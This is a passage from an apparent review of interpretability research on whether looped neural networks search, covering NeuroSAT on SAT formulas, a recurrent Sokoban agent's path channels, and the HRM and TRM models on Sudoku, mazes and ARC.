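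Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compared a retrained NeuroSAT with classical methods, running it for twice as many iterations as there were variables. On random formulas with three literals per clause and up to 256 variables, it solved 84% of the solvable cases, against 99.98% for a classical local search. With four literals per clause, the figures were 48% and 95%. They also estimated that, on very large formulas with three literals per clause, NeuroSAT stops finding solutions above about 3.8 clauses per variable and local search above about 4.2. Above about 4.27, such formulas usually have no solution.

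### The loop as local search

Local search starts from a complete assignment and repairs it. A well-known version, WalkSAT, starts from a random one, picks a failed clause, flips one of its variables, and repeats until every clause holds. In the example, if all three variables start as false, only clause 1 fails. Flipping a fixes it but breaks clause 2, and flipping c then solves the problem. Flipping b first would break clause 4, and the search would have to reverse that flip later.

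A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true. Flipping a variable breaks every clause it supports, so some versions of WalkSAT tend to flip variables that support few clauses. In the example, c supports no clauses after a is flipped, so flipping c breaks none.

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for these quantities inside NeuroSAT. They ran the trained network for 500 iterations on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. The literals' vectors varied mostly along a single direction, and a literal's position along it gave its truth value. On average, only 2% to 7% of variables had the same value as their negation, so the researchers could read a nearly complete assignment at every iteration.

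After the first iteration, this assignment matched a majority vote, which makes a variable true if at least as many clauses contain it as contain its negation. A majority vote already solves the small example. A variable's distance from zero along the main direction tracked its support. Unsupported variables were closest to zero, and the loop flipped only variables near zero. From iteration 30 onwards, it flipped fewer than two per iteration on average. Shoham and colleagues summarised the network as a short algorithm that takes a majority vote, computes the supports over 30 iterations, then repeatedly flips a randomly chosen variable, favouring those with low support. They present this as the network's guiding principles rather than an exact copy.

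Two further results suggest that support matters to the outcome. Among variables that supported one clause, 76% lay in the expected range in successful runs, compared with 60% in failed runs that ended close to a solution and 43% in failed runs that ended far from one. Another experiment used formulas of 15,000 clauses and three variables that have the same value in every solution. When one clause that those values violated was added, the network moved the three variables into the low-support region. Adding a similar clause about variables that were free to change had no such effect.

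Shoham and colleagues make no claim about what guides the network's flips during the first 30 iterations, when it flips tens of variables per iteration and gets closer to a solution. NeuroSAT was trained with 26 iterations, so the phase that resembles WalkSAT begins after the point where training runs ended. Unless the early phase is much shorter on small formulas, the network solved its 40-variable test formulas during this unexplained phase.

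Shoham and colleagues also built a WalkSAT variant that flips mostly unsupported variables. It converged about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT, but NeuroSAT converged faster still, so the textbook version doesn't capture everything NeuroSAT does. They then trained a much smaller network to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors and reported the same accuracy, but in their detailed results, at 4.25 clauses per variable, NeuroSAT solved 43% of formulas and the smaller network solved 16%.

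Li, Guo and Si (2023) also found, in the broader comparison *G4SATBench*, that several message-passing networks learned something like greedy local search but not backtracking.

### The loop as approximate optimisation

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, compare NeuroSAT with two other classical methods. Belief propagation estimates, for each variable, the share of solutions in which it is true. Without clause 4, the example has two solutions: a and c true with b false, or b true with a and c false. Each variable is true in one of the two, so its probability is ½. Belief propagation passes messages between clauses and variables, much as NeuroSAT does, and is exact when the graph has no loops. A procedure called decimation then produces an assignment by repeatedly fixing the variables with the most extreme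 probabilities, simplifying the formula and running the algorithm again. Survey propagation extends belief propagation by letting a variable also be undecided.

The results do not suggest that NeuroSAT runs belief propagation or survey propagation. On satisfiable 40-variable formulas, belief propagation solved 42% and a simplified NeuroSAT solved 80%. On formulas derived from logic circuits, the figures were 0.5% and 85%. Survey propagation solved none of the graph formulas on which Selsam and colleagues had tested the original network. Belief propagation also averages over all solutions, whereas NeuroSAT settles on one. Hůla and colleagues found that different random starting vectors often led it to different solutions.

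Those random starts also break ties between literals. The original NeuroSAT gives every literal the same starting vector. Without clause 4, each literal in the example appears in exactly one clause and each clause has two literals, so all six vectors would stay identical and could never form two clusters. Random starts helped on ordinary problems too. Using 32 starts instead of one raised the share of 40-variable formulas solved from 80% to 89%, and the share of 9×9 Latin squares (number puzzles with a single solution) solved from 47.5% to 96%. The loop therefore often gets stuck, and where it ends depends on where it starts, unlike the path-independent networks that Anil and colleagues studied.

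The second comparison is with semidefinite relaxation, which tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. It represents each variable by a number y that is 1 or −1, with y₀ standing for "true". The clause "a or b" then has the value

¼ (3 + y₀·y_a + y₀·y_b − y_a·y_b)

which is 0 if both variables are false and 1 otherwise. The relaxation replaces each number with a vector of length 1, so that two vectors can agree partly instead of completely or not at all. A solver turns the vectors to make the sum of the clause values as large as possible, and then makes each variable true or false according to which side its vector falls on. With two literals per clause, a standard way of rounding guarantees, on average, at least 87.8% of the largest number of clauses that any assignment could satisfy.

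Hůla and colleagues computed this sum from NeuroSAT's vectors after each iteration, on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. The sum rose over the iterations but ended below the value that a standard solver reached. Optimising the final vectors further closed most of the gaps. The entries that changed most were those involving the vector for "true", which they had only estimated.

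This is weak evidence for the relaxation, because any method that satisfies more clauses as it runs, including WalkSAT, would tend to raise the sum. Training results also count against a close match. A network trained on a relaxed objective classified about 73% of formulas correctly, compared with about 85% for one trained on the yes-or-no answer. Optimising the vectors directly, without a network, gave about 65%. Hůla and colleagues acknowledge that the precise mechanism remains unknown.

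Mojžíšek and colleagues develop the same idea by counting the violated clauses after each iteration. On a 40-variable formula, a random assignment violates about 21 of 228 clauses. In their networks, this count fell quickly at first and then slowly, with occasional rises. They interpret each iteration as a small step that improves a hidden measure of clause satisfaction. Unlike a semidefinite relaxation, this measure must have local optima, because the iterations can get stuck. They have not yet derived the measure from the network's weights.

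### Whether this is search

NeuroSAT fits the definition of search used here better than the maze networks do, because that definition requires candidates, evaluation and revision. Its state encodes a nearly complete assignment early on, its clause vectors reflect how many of each clause's literals are true, and its later changes fall on the variables whose flips break the fewest clauses. If this is local search, it repairs one candidate instead of comparing several. Belief propagation would qualify as search only once decimation began proposing values. A continuous relaxation would be closer to refining an estimate, because it adjusts partial truth values and produces a candidate only when they are rounded.

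The network learned a search-like procedure only when its training data offered no shortcut. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable case contained one of three small contradictions. This network classified every test formula correctly, apparently by recognising those contradictions, and the researchers found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

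Mojžíšek and colleagues describe training as an outer optimisation that sets the weights, and the loop as an inner one that sets the variables. The inner optimisation is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is to satisfy clauses, whereas the network was trained to give correct yes-or-no answers about satisfiability. These objectives are compatible here because finding a solution proves that the answer is yes.

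An experimenter could distinguish local search from continuous optimisation by stopping the loop partway, replacing every literal's vector with the average vector for "true" or "false", and letting it continue. A loop doing local search should recover quickly, because it needs only the current assignment and can recompute support from the formula. A loop doing continuous optimisation should lose much of its progress, because it also needs to store how strongly each variable leans towards true or false.

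Mojžíšek and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a network that periodically rounds its state to an assignment, adds random changes and continues from there. With about 300 total iterations, it classified 68.7% of 100-variable formulas correctly when it rounded every 20 iterations and 76.2% when it rounded every 50. Frequent rounding therefore seems to discard something useful, as we would expect if the network were doing continuous optimisation. But the random changes could also explain the loss, and even a local search would need several iterations after each rounding to recompute its supports. A cleaner test on NeuroSAT would leave out the random changes and count how many iterations the network takes to recover after rounding.

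## A recurrent agent that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have not yet worked out NeuroSAT's procedure from its weights. They have made more progress with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, partly because its latent state has the same layout as the game board. They have found each box's planned route in that state, watched routes grow and shrink as the network iterates, and traced some of this behavior to particular weights.

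### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the end. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as SAT and probably harder.

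The agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* plays levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid whose edge squares are all walls. Its network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with the gated memory of an LSTM, like the block in NeuralSolver. Each layer stores 32 numbers (channels) for every square of the board. Most later work examines DRC(3,3), which stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before every move. Each run is an internal tick, or one iteration of the loop. Every layer receives the board at every tick, so the network has recall. The latent state carries over from one move to the next.

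Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards rather than correct answers. The agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training made a move more likely when it led to more reward than the network had predicted. The method is model-free, meaning that the designers built in no component for predicting the next board or looking ahead.

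After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. Its performance fell only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave the trained agent more computation by keeping it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its ticks continued. This improved its results by about 5% on a medium-difficulty set of levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times. An LSTM without the spatial layout did not improve with the extra steps.

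Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights. It solved 76.6% of medium levels without extra thinking steps, and six thinking steps, or 18 ticks, raised the success rate by 4.7%. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, an example of overthinking.

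The thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, the unaided agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one example, it pushed a box into a position that blocked another box's way to its target. After six thinking steps, the agent moved the boxes in an order that kept the way clear.

The number of thinking steps a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising routes first. This is evidence against the agent using an A*-like procedure, but it does not rule out other kinds of search.

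### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, losing 0.1 points with each step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training favoured this habit because the ticks continue while the agent walks, and losing a few tenths of a point is worthwhile if the extra ticks let it solve a level worth 10.

They found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, while the total number of steps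 spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

Pacing therefore works somewhat like a learned halting rule, with the step penalty in the role of Graves's time penalty. But the network may have no explicit signal for pacing, since a probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did only modestly better than always predicting that it was.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a possible answer to both. A probe given only the 32 numbers at one square did far better than probes given only the board, and almost as well as a probe also given the numbers at the eight surrounding squares, so the plan for a square is stored at that square.

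The probes' predictions for individual squares usually combine into connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans also seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several routes developing at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short but blocked one, which Bush and colleagues present as qualitative evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

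Their evidence that the plan controls the agent is stronger, because they changed the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, and at each step added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the first move of the long route until the agent made that move. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for interventions in each of the network's three layers, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

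| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's walk | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were handmade and simple. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues applied the idea to a standard set of hard levels, where a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour to match in 49.3% of cases. Because some directions would have trapped the box, the researchers also tried all three alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned walk had little effect, with corresponding figures of 7.1% and 20.7%, so the walk seems to follow from the plan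 for the boxes.

### How the ticks build a route

The probes show what the plan is but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels already hold the plan, so it can be read without probes. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. They inspected all 96 channels of DRC(3,3) and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the planned moves of boxes, the agent, or both.

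To test this classification, they erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and recomputed it from the current board, so the channel could still respond to the board but kept no information from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

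Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could examine the weights between those channels. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square. Some kernels copy a value from one square to the next in the direction of the push, and others copy it in the opposite direction.

Suppose a box stands on the third square of a corridor and the target is the seventh. The box has to be pushed right from squares 3, 4, 5 and 6. In idealised form, the network first marks two squares in a "box right" channel: square 3, because the box is there, and square 6, because a push right from there would reach the target. The forward kernel then marks square 4 and the backward kernel marks square 5, so the two segments meet. The kernels would also mark squares 7 and 2, but the target and the box add negative values there, which stop the route from growing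 past its ends. Walls also stop the route by adding negative values.

Other kernels pass a value from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. Together the kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so the network learned part of a model of the game during training, although nobody built one in.

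### What the network scores and discards

The network scores partial routes for individual boxes and discards some of them. A route's score is the strength of the activation along it, which targets raise and obstacles lower.

The network prunes routes that run into walls. The squares at the end of such a route take negative values, and the same kernels that extended the route carry those values back along it. In one 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back towards the junction until the other branch became stronger, and that branch joined the route growing from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the failed route and planned a path through the wall.

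They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned move next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its strength in a single step. Removing the negative value preserved the planned move in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% of cases in short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

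The other way is competition between the short-term channels for the four directions. At each square, these channels suppress one another until only the strongest remains active. Long-term channels do not compete this way, so the network can store a later push across a square that another box will cross first. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were active at first, but only one remained after a few ticks. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

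Unlike dead-end filling, the DRC holds competing proposals and drops some because of the obstacles they meet. Evidence from interventions supports both the pruning and the competition. The DRC therefore meets the definition of search used here, though the candidates are route segments and the comparisons happen square by square.

This local scoring probably explains why the 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. That study looked for a value for each whole plan and for several plans held at once, and found neither. A probe for the value of a whole plan would miss a score spread over many squares.

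The 2025 study goes further, presenting the agent as a mesa-optimizer with a learned objective that differs from its reward. The reward subtracts points for every step, so it favours short solutions, but the activations do not encode a route's length. The network normally finds the shorter route only because that route connects first. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two routes already drawn, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

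This shows that the competition does not measure length, but it is weaker evidence that the network has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires the system to represent the objective explicitly. In the DRC, the same number represents a planned push and serves as its score, so it is unclear what would count as the objective. A more direct test would be to change which squares the network treats as targets and check whether the same kernels route boxes to them.

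### Why larger levels defeat it

The DRC's output layer fits only 10×10 boards, so the 2024 study replaced it with a probe that reads the next move from the latent state. The agent then solved 64 of 484 published levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. It also solved zigzag corridors up to 15×15 but failed on every larger one, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

More ticks did not help because a route's activation in the path channels fades as the route gets longer, and the trained weights are only strong enough for the distances on a small board. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the latent state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic. As in DT-L, extrapolation depended on the strength of the repeated step as well as the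 number of repetitions.

### How far the evidence reaches

The interventions tested how the plan steers the agent, how walls prune routes and how the network picks one direction over another, although the last was tested on only one constructed level. The claim that plans grow from both ends comes mainly from reading the weights and watching activations, with some support from the experiment that strengthened the kernels. The link between better plans and more levels solved is a correlation. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit of thinking time emerged during training together with the decodable plans, but both could depend on something else.

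This work mostly concerns one game and one design, whose state matches the board square for square, though Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game. A design without that match might learn something else. The 2025 study found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and Bush and colleagues had trained their agent separately, so the result is not an accident of one training run. But the three interpretability studies share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

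A network may not need recurrence to form a plan. The 2024 study decoded a plan about as well from a feed-forward network as from the recurrent one. The feed-forward network formed its plan across its layers in a single pass. It could not refine the plan with thinking steps, and it solved fewer of the harder levels.

The largest gap in this explanation is how the network handles the boxes' effects on one another. The kernels account for how it finds a route for one box, but much of Sokoban's difficulty is in moving the boxes in an order that doesn't trap the others. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

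## Small recursive models on Sudoku, mazes and ARC

The Sokoban agent needed a billion training steps, and its latent state had the same layout as the game board. In 2025, two small models that repeated a block of general-purpose layers reached high scores on hard puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described the first, HRM, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both models solve Sudoku puzzles that simple elimination cannot, but researchers disagree about whether they do it by searching.

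### One Sudoku cell, solved two ways

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Constraint propagation fills cells by elimination, as in the earlier four-by-four example. If a cell's row contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column contains 5 and 6, and its box contains 7 and 8, the cell must be 9.

Now suppose the row does not yet contain a 4, so this cell, A, could be 4 or 9. Elimination has also narrowed three other cells to two options each:

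| | Column 1 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A: 4 or 9 | B: 4 or 5 |
| Row 5 | C: 1 or 4 | D: 1 or 5 |

No cell has only one option, so elimination stops. A solver that uses trial and revision writes 4 in A. B must then be 5 and C must be 1, which leaves no digit for D, so the solver erases the 4 and writes 9. This is search because the solver proposes a candidate, evaluates it and rejects it.

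A solver can reach the same answer without a wrong guess by using a more elaborate rule. If D is 1, then C is 4, and if D is 5, then B is 4. Either way, A's row or column contains a 4, so A must be 9. Whether a puzzle requires search therefore depends on which rules the solver knows, and a network that writes 9 in A could have used either method.

Wang and colleagues compiled a benchmark called Sudoku-Extreme, which includes puzzles that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a solver that uses logic to reduce guessing, had to backtrack. It backtracked an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. These counts depend on tdoku's rules, and a network that had learned other rules might need fewer guesses or none. The training set has 1,000 puzzles, which researchers multiply by relabelling digits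 and rearranging rows and columns. The test set has about 423,000 puzzles.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM has 27 million weights and two latent states, z_L and z_H. A low-level network updates z_L at every step, using z_L, z_H and the puzzle. A high-level network updates z_H only after several low-level steps, using the latest z_L. The output map computes the answer from z_H.

Wang and colleagues took the idea of two speeds from the brain. They argue that an ordinary loop settles too early, so further iterations do nothing. In HRM, z_L can settle while z_H stays fixed, and each change to z_H then gives z_L a new state to settle towards.

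In the HRM experiments, one segment consists of two low-level updates and one high-level update, done twice. Each update passes through four layers, so a segment has 6 × 4 = 24 layers. The model runs up to 16 segments, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers.

After every segment, training compares the current answer with the solution and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the state the last one left, but training does not backpropagate through earlier segments. This resembles the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues, because in both, the network learns to improve whatever state it receives.

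Training also simplifies the gradient calculation within a segment by tracking only the last update of each state. Wang and colleagues justify this with the equilibrium-network formula, in which the fixed point's response to the weights includes the factor (I − ∂f/∂z)^(−1). HRM's training replaces that factor with I. In the earlier example, where the block multiplies a number by 0.5 and adds 3, the fixed point's true rate of change with respect to the multiplier was 12. The shortcut gives 6, which has the right sign but half the size. The formula also assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, which HRM does not guarantee.

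A halting head estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Stopping is worth 1 if the answer is entirely right and 0 otherwise, and continuing is worth the higher of the two values after the next segment. Training moves on to another puzzle once stopping has the higher estimate and a randomly chosen minimum number of segments has run. On Sudoku-Extreme, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, training moved on after fewer than two segments on average, but the released code runs all 16 segments at test time.

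HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. An eight-layer transformer of the same size, with no loop and trained on the same 1,000 puzzles, solved none. Three language models from early 2025 that wrote out chains of thought also solved none.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the analogy with the brain. She showed that z_H is simply the current answer in encoded form, and called it y. The other state, z, holds intermediate work that the output map cannot read directly as a solution. A single two-layer network f updates both. Starting from fixed values of y and z, TRM works on a puzzle x as follows:

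1. Update the work six times: z ← f(x + y + z).
2. Update the answer once: y ← f(y + z).
3. Do steps 1 and 2 three times in total. Training tracks the effect of the weights only through the third round.
4. Decode y into a grid. In training, compare the grid with the solution and adjust the weights. The halting head learns to predict whether the whole grid is right.
5. Carry y and z forward and return to step 1, for up to 16 passes. In training, stop earlier if the halting head predicts a correct grid.

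The puzzle x is an input only in step 1, so its presence or absence indicates which state the network should update. Each pass applies the two-layer network f 21 times, which makes 42 layers, so 16 passes give an effective depth of 672.

TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with about five million weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
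| TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's halting rule | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| No running average of the weights | 79.9% |
| Four layers, with three updates of z per round | 79.5% |
| Attention between cells instead of fixed mixing weights | 74.7% |
| Two rounds, each with two updates of z | 73.7% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

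The shortcut lowers accuracy by far the most. With it, TRM barely outperforms HRM, even with all its other changes. HRM's weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in how training adjusted the loop. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a solver that looks for a true fixed point, as equilibrium networks do. Training slowed and accuracy fell, so she concluded that convergence to a fixed point is not essential.

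The two states are not essential either. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) uses one state in which some channels change quickly and others slowly, and reads the answer only from the slow ones. With the same number of weights and the same amount of computation, this network solved 3.8 percentage points more of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles than the paper's retrained TRM. The benefit may come from separating quick work from a slowly changing answer, whether in two states or one.

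### Mazes and ARC

Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. HRM solved 74.5% of them and TRM with attention solved 85.3%. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku, which uses fixed mixing weights, solved none. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that this design has too much capacity on large grids.

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each task shows two or three examples of an input grid and its transformed output, and a solver gets two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. On the public tasks of the first version, HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6%. On the harder second version, HRM scored 5.0% and TRM 7.8%. HRM beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5% on the first version, but Grok-4 with a custom program around it had already reached 79.6%.

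ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM independently in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks from the first version of the benchmark and 2% on those from the second. Replacing its two coupled networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the rest of the training procedure, lowered the score by only about five points.

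The loop over segments had a much larger effect. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight segments doubled it. But most of this gain came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run for only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running it for more segments at test time added less.

The loop might matter little at test time on ARC because HRM never sees a task's examples when it answers. It receives the input grid and a code identifying the puzzle, and it must have learned in training which transformation belongs to that code. The training set includes the example pairs from the test tasks, but not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those tasks alone, without the 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared with the original 41%. HRM thus infers the rule largely during training, and the loop applies a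 rule that the weights already contain.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports the same dependence in TRM. Its accuracy fell to zero when the code was blank or random, and it reached most of its final accuracy after the first recursion step. Wang and colleagues had also found that extra computation at test time hardly helped HRM on ARC but helped considerably on Sudoku. ARC scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the loop searches, and most of the dispute concerns Sudoku.

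### Depth-first search or guessing

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer after every step. In mazes, the model seemed to explore several routes at once and then remove blocked or inefficient ones. In Sudoku, cells changed back and forth in a way that resembled depth-first search, which follows one line of guesses until it fails, then returns to the last choice. On ARC tasks, the grid improved more steadily. The researchers say a definitive account of the algorithm is beyond the scope of their work.

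HRM's maze pictures fit dead-end filling as well as they fit search, as did those of the earlier maze networks. Its Sudoku pictures are weak evidence of search because HRM writes a digit in every cell at every step, so it will often change digits and break rules whatever its method. A depth-first search must also keep track of which options it has already tried, and nobody has found such a record in HRM's state.

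Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found behaviour on individual puzzles that fits badly with careful search. They gave HRM completed grids with one row or a single cell blanked out, and it kept the right answer on only about 75% of them. On some, it solved the puzzle within two segments and then changed the answer to a wrong one. On others, it never filled in the one missing digit correctly.

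They attribute the failures to the training data. Every training puzzle is very hard, and each segment learns to solve it in one go, so the network rarely practises on nearly finished grids. Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. The failures therefore show that HRM had not learned to leave every correct grid unchanged, but they don't show how it solves hard puzzles.

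Averaged over many hard puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly to a moderate level and stays there for many segments. It then either falls abruptly to zero or never reaches it. Ren and Liu plotted the path of the latent state in two dimensions and found four kinds of run. Some reach the solution in the first few segments. Others linger near one point and then jump to the solution. Failed runs either wander without settling or converge to a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid.

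In one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the loop from many different states around a right and a wrong fixed point. The loop usually went to the nearer one, although runs that began nearer the wrong one sometimes escaped. They also scored grids by counting surplus digits, so a row with two 4s adds one to the score and a legal grid scores zero. The score was at a shallow minimum around the wrong fixed point. It rose slightly on the way to the right one before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would stay trapped at the wrong one. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this score.

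They conclude that HRM guesses a fixed point and often gets stuck there. Their main evidence that the segments do not build up an answer is the long plateau. But a search can also plateau, since a backtracking solver's grid stays wrong until it finds the solution. NeuroSAT also gave weak votes for many iterations before nearly all of them switched. The plateau is evidence against steady refinement, but whether the network is searching during it depends on what makes its state change.

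### Refinement, and search among attractors

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) instead calls HRM's procedure "constraint-aware iterative refinement". It first compares HRM with four other networks on Sudoku-Extreme. An ordinary transformer and a classical recurrent network, neither of which repeatedly updates the whole puzzle, still had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong at the end. A looped transformer with a single state and a Universal Transformer improved over 16 steps, much as HRM did, and the looped transformer solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that the loop matters and the hierarchy contributes little.

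They then intervened on the two states. On Sudoku, freezing z_H after the first step cut the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing z_L had a negligible effect. Inserting z_H from another puzzle moved the output towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits. On mazes, inserting z_L from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onwards, while inserting z_H had little effect until the last step. The same design can therefore store its partial solution in different states for different tasks.

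The evidence for "constraint-aware" is less direct. Linear probes could read from the state whether a row, column or box broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy at the final step. But when Rodrigues and Kang erased the directions the probes used, the network's performance changed no more than when they erased random ones. A search would need something like this information to reject a bad grid, but the experiment gives no sign that HRM uses it in that form. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a latent state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 highest-ranked features did no more damage than removing 50 random ones, so what the computation depends on seems to be spread widely across the state.

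The evidence for "refinement" also conflicts less with Ren and Liu's findings than the labels suggest. Rodrigues and Kang's smooth improvement is an average over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu found smooth averages too. If different puzzles jump to their solutions at different steps, the average improves gradually even though no single puzzle does.

Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) offer a third reading in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, which studies TRM. An attractor is a fixed point or cycle that draws in nearby states, and the landscape is the arrangement of all the loop's attractors for a given puzzle. *Open Problems*, an online overview of the field, quotes their conclusion that recursive reasoning is "not incremental refinement but adaptive search on an attractor landscape".

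On this reading, the plateaus and wrong attractors that Ren and Liu found are real, but moving from one attractor to another is progress. That movement would count as search in the sense used here if each attractor were a candidate solution and the network left it because it was wrong. If the network left wrong and right attractors equally often, it would only be wandering. We can distinguish the two cases by running the loop for much longer and comparing what the network does before and after it finds the solution.

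### Running the loop for longer

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs, one with attention and one with fixed mixing weights, for 512 passes instead of the usual 16, without changing the weights or adding noise. They tested both on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles from a list of especially hard ones. At pass 16, the attention model had solved 59.2% of the puzzles and the other model 74.4%. By pass 512, these shares had risen to 87.5% and 91.9%. In both models, more than two-thirds of the apparent failures at pass 16 were puzzles that needed more passes to solve.

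This differs somewhat from the extrapolation of the prefix-sum and maze networks, because the grids, like chessboards, are the same size as in training. But the gains from extra iterations are far larger than they were on chess. The puzzles that needed more passes were not obviously harder, and those still unsolved at pass 512 had a slightly lower median difficulty rating than the rest.

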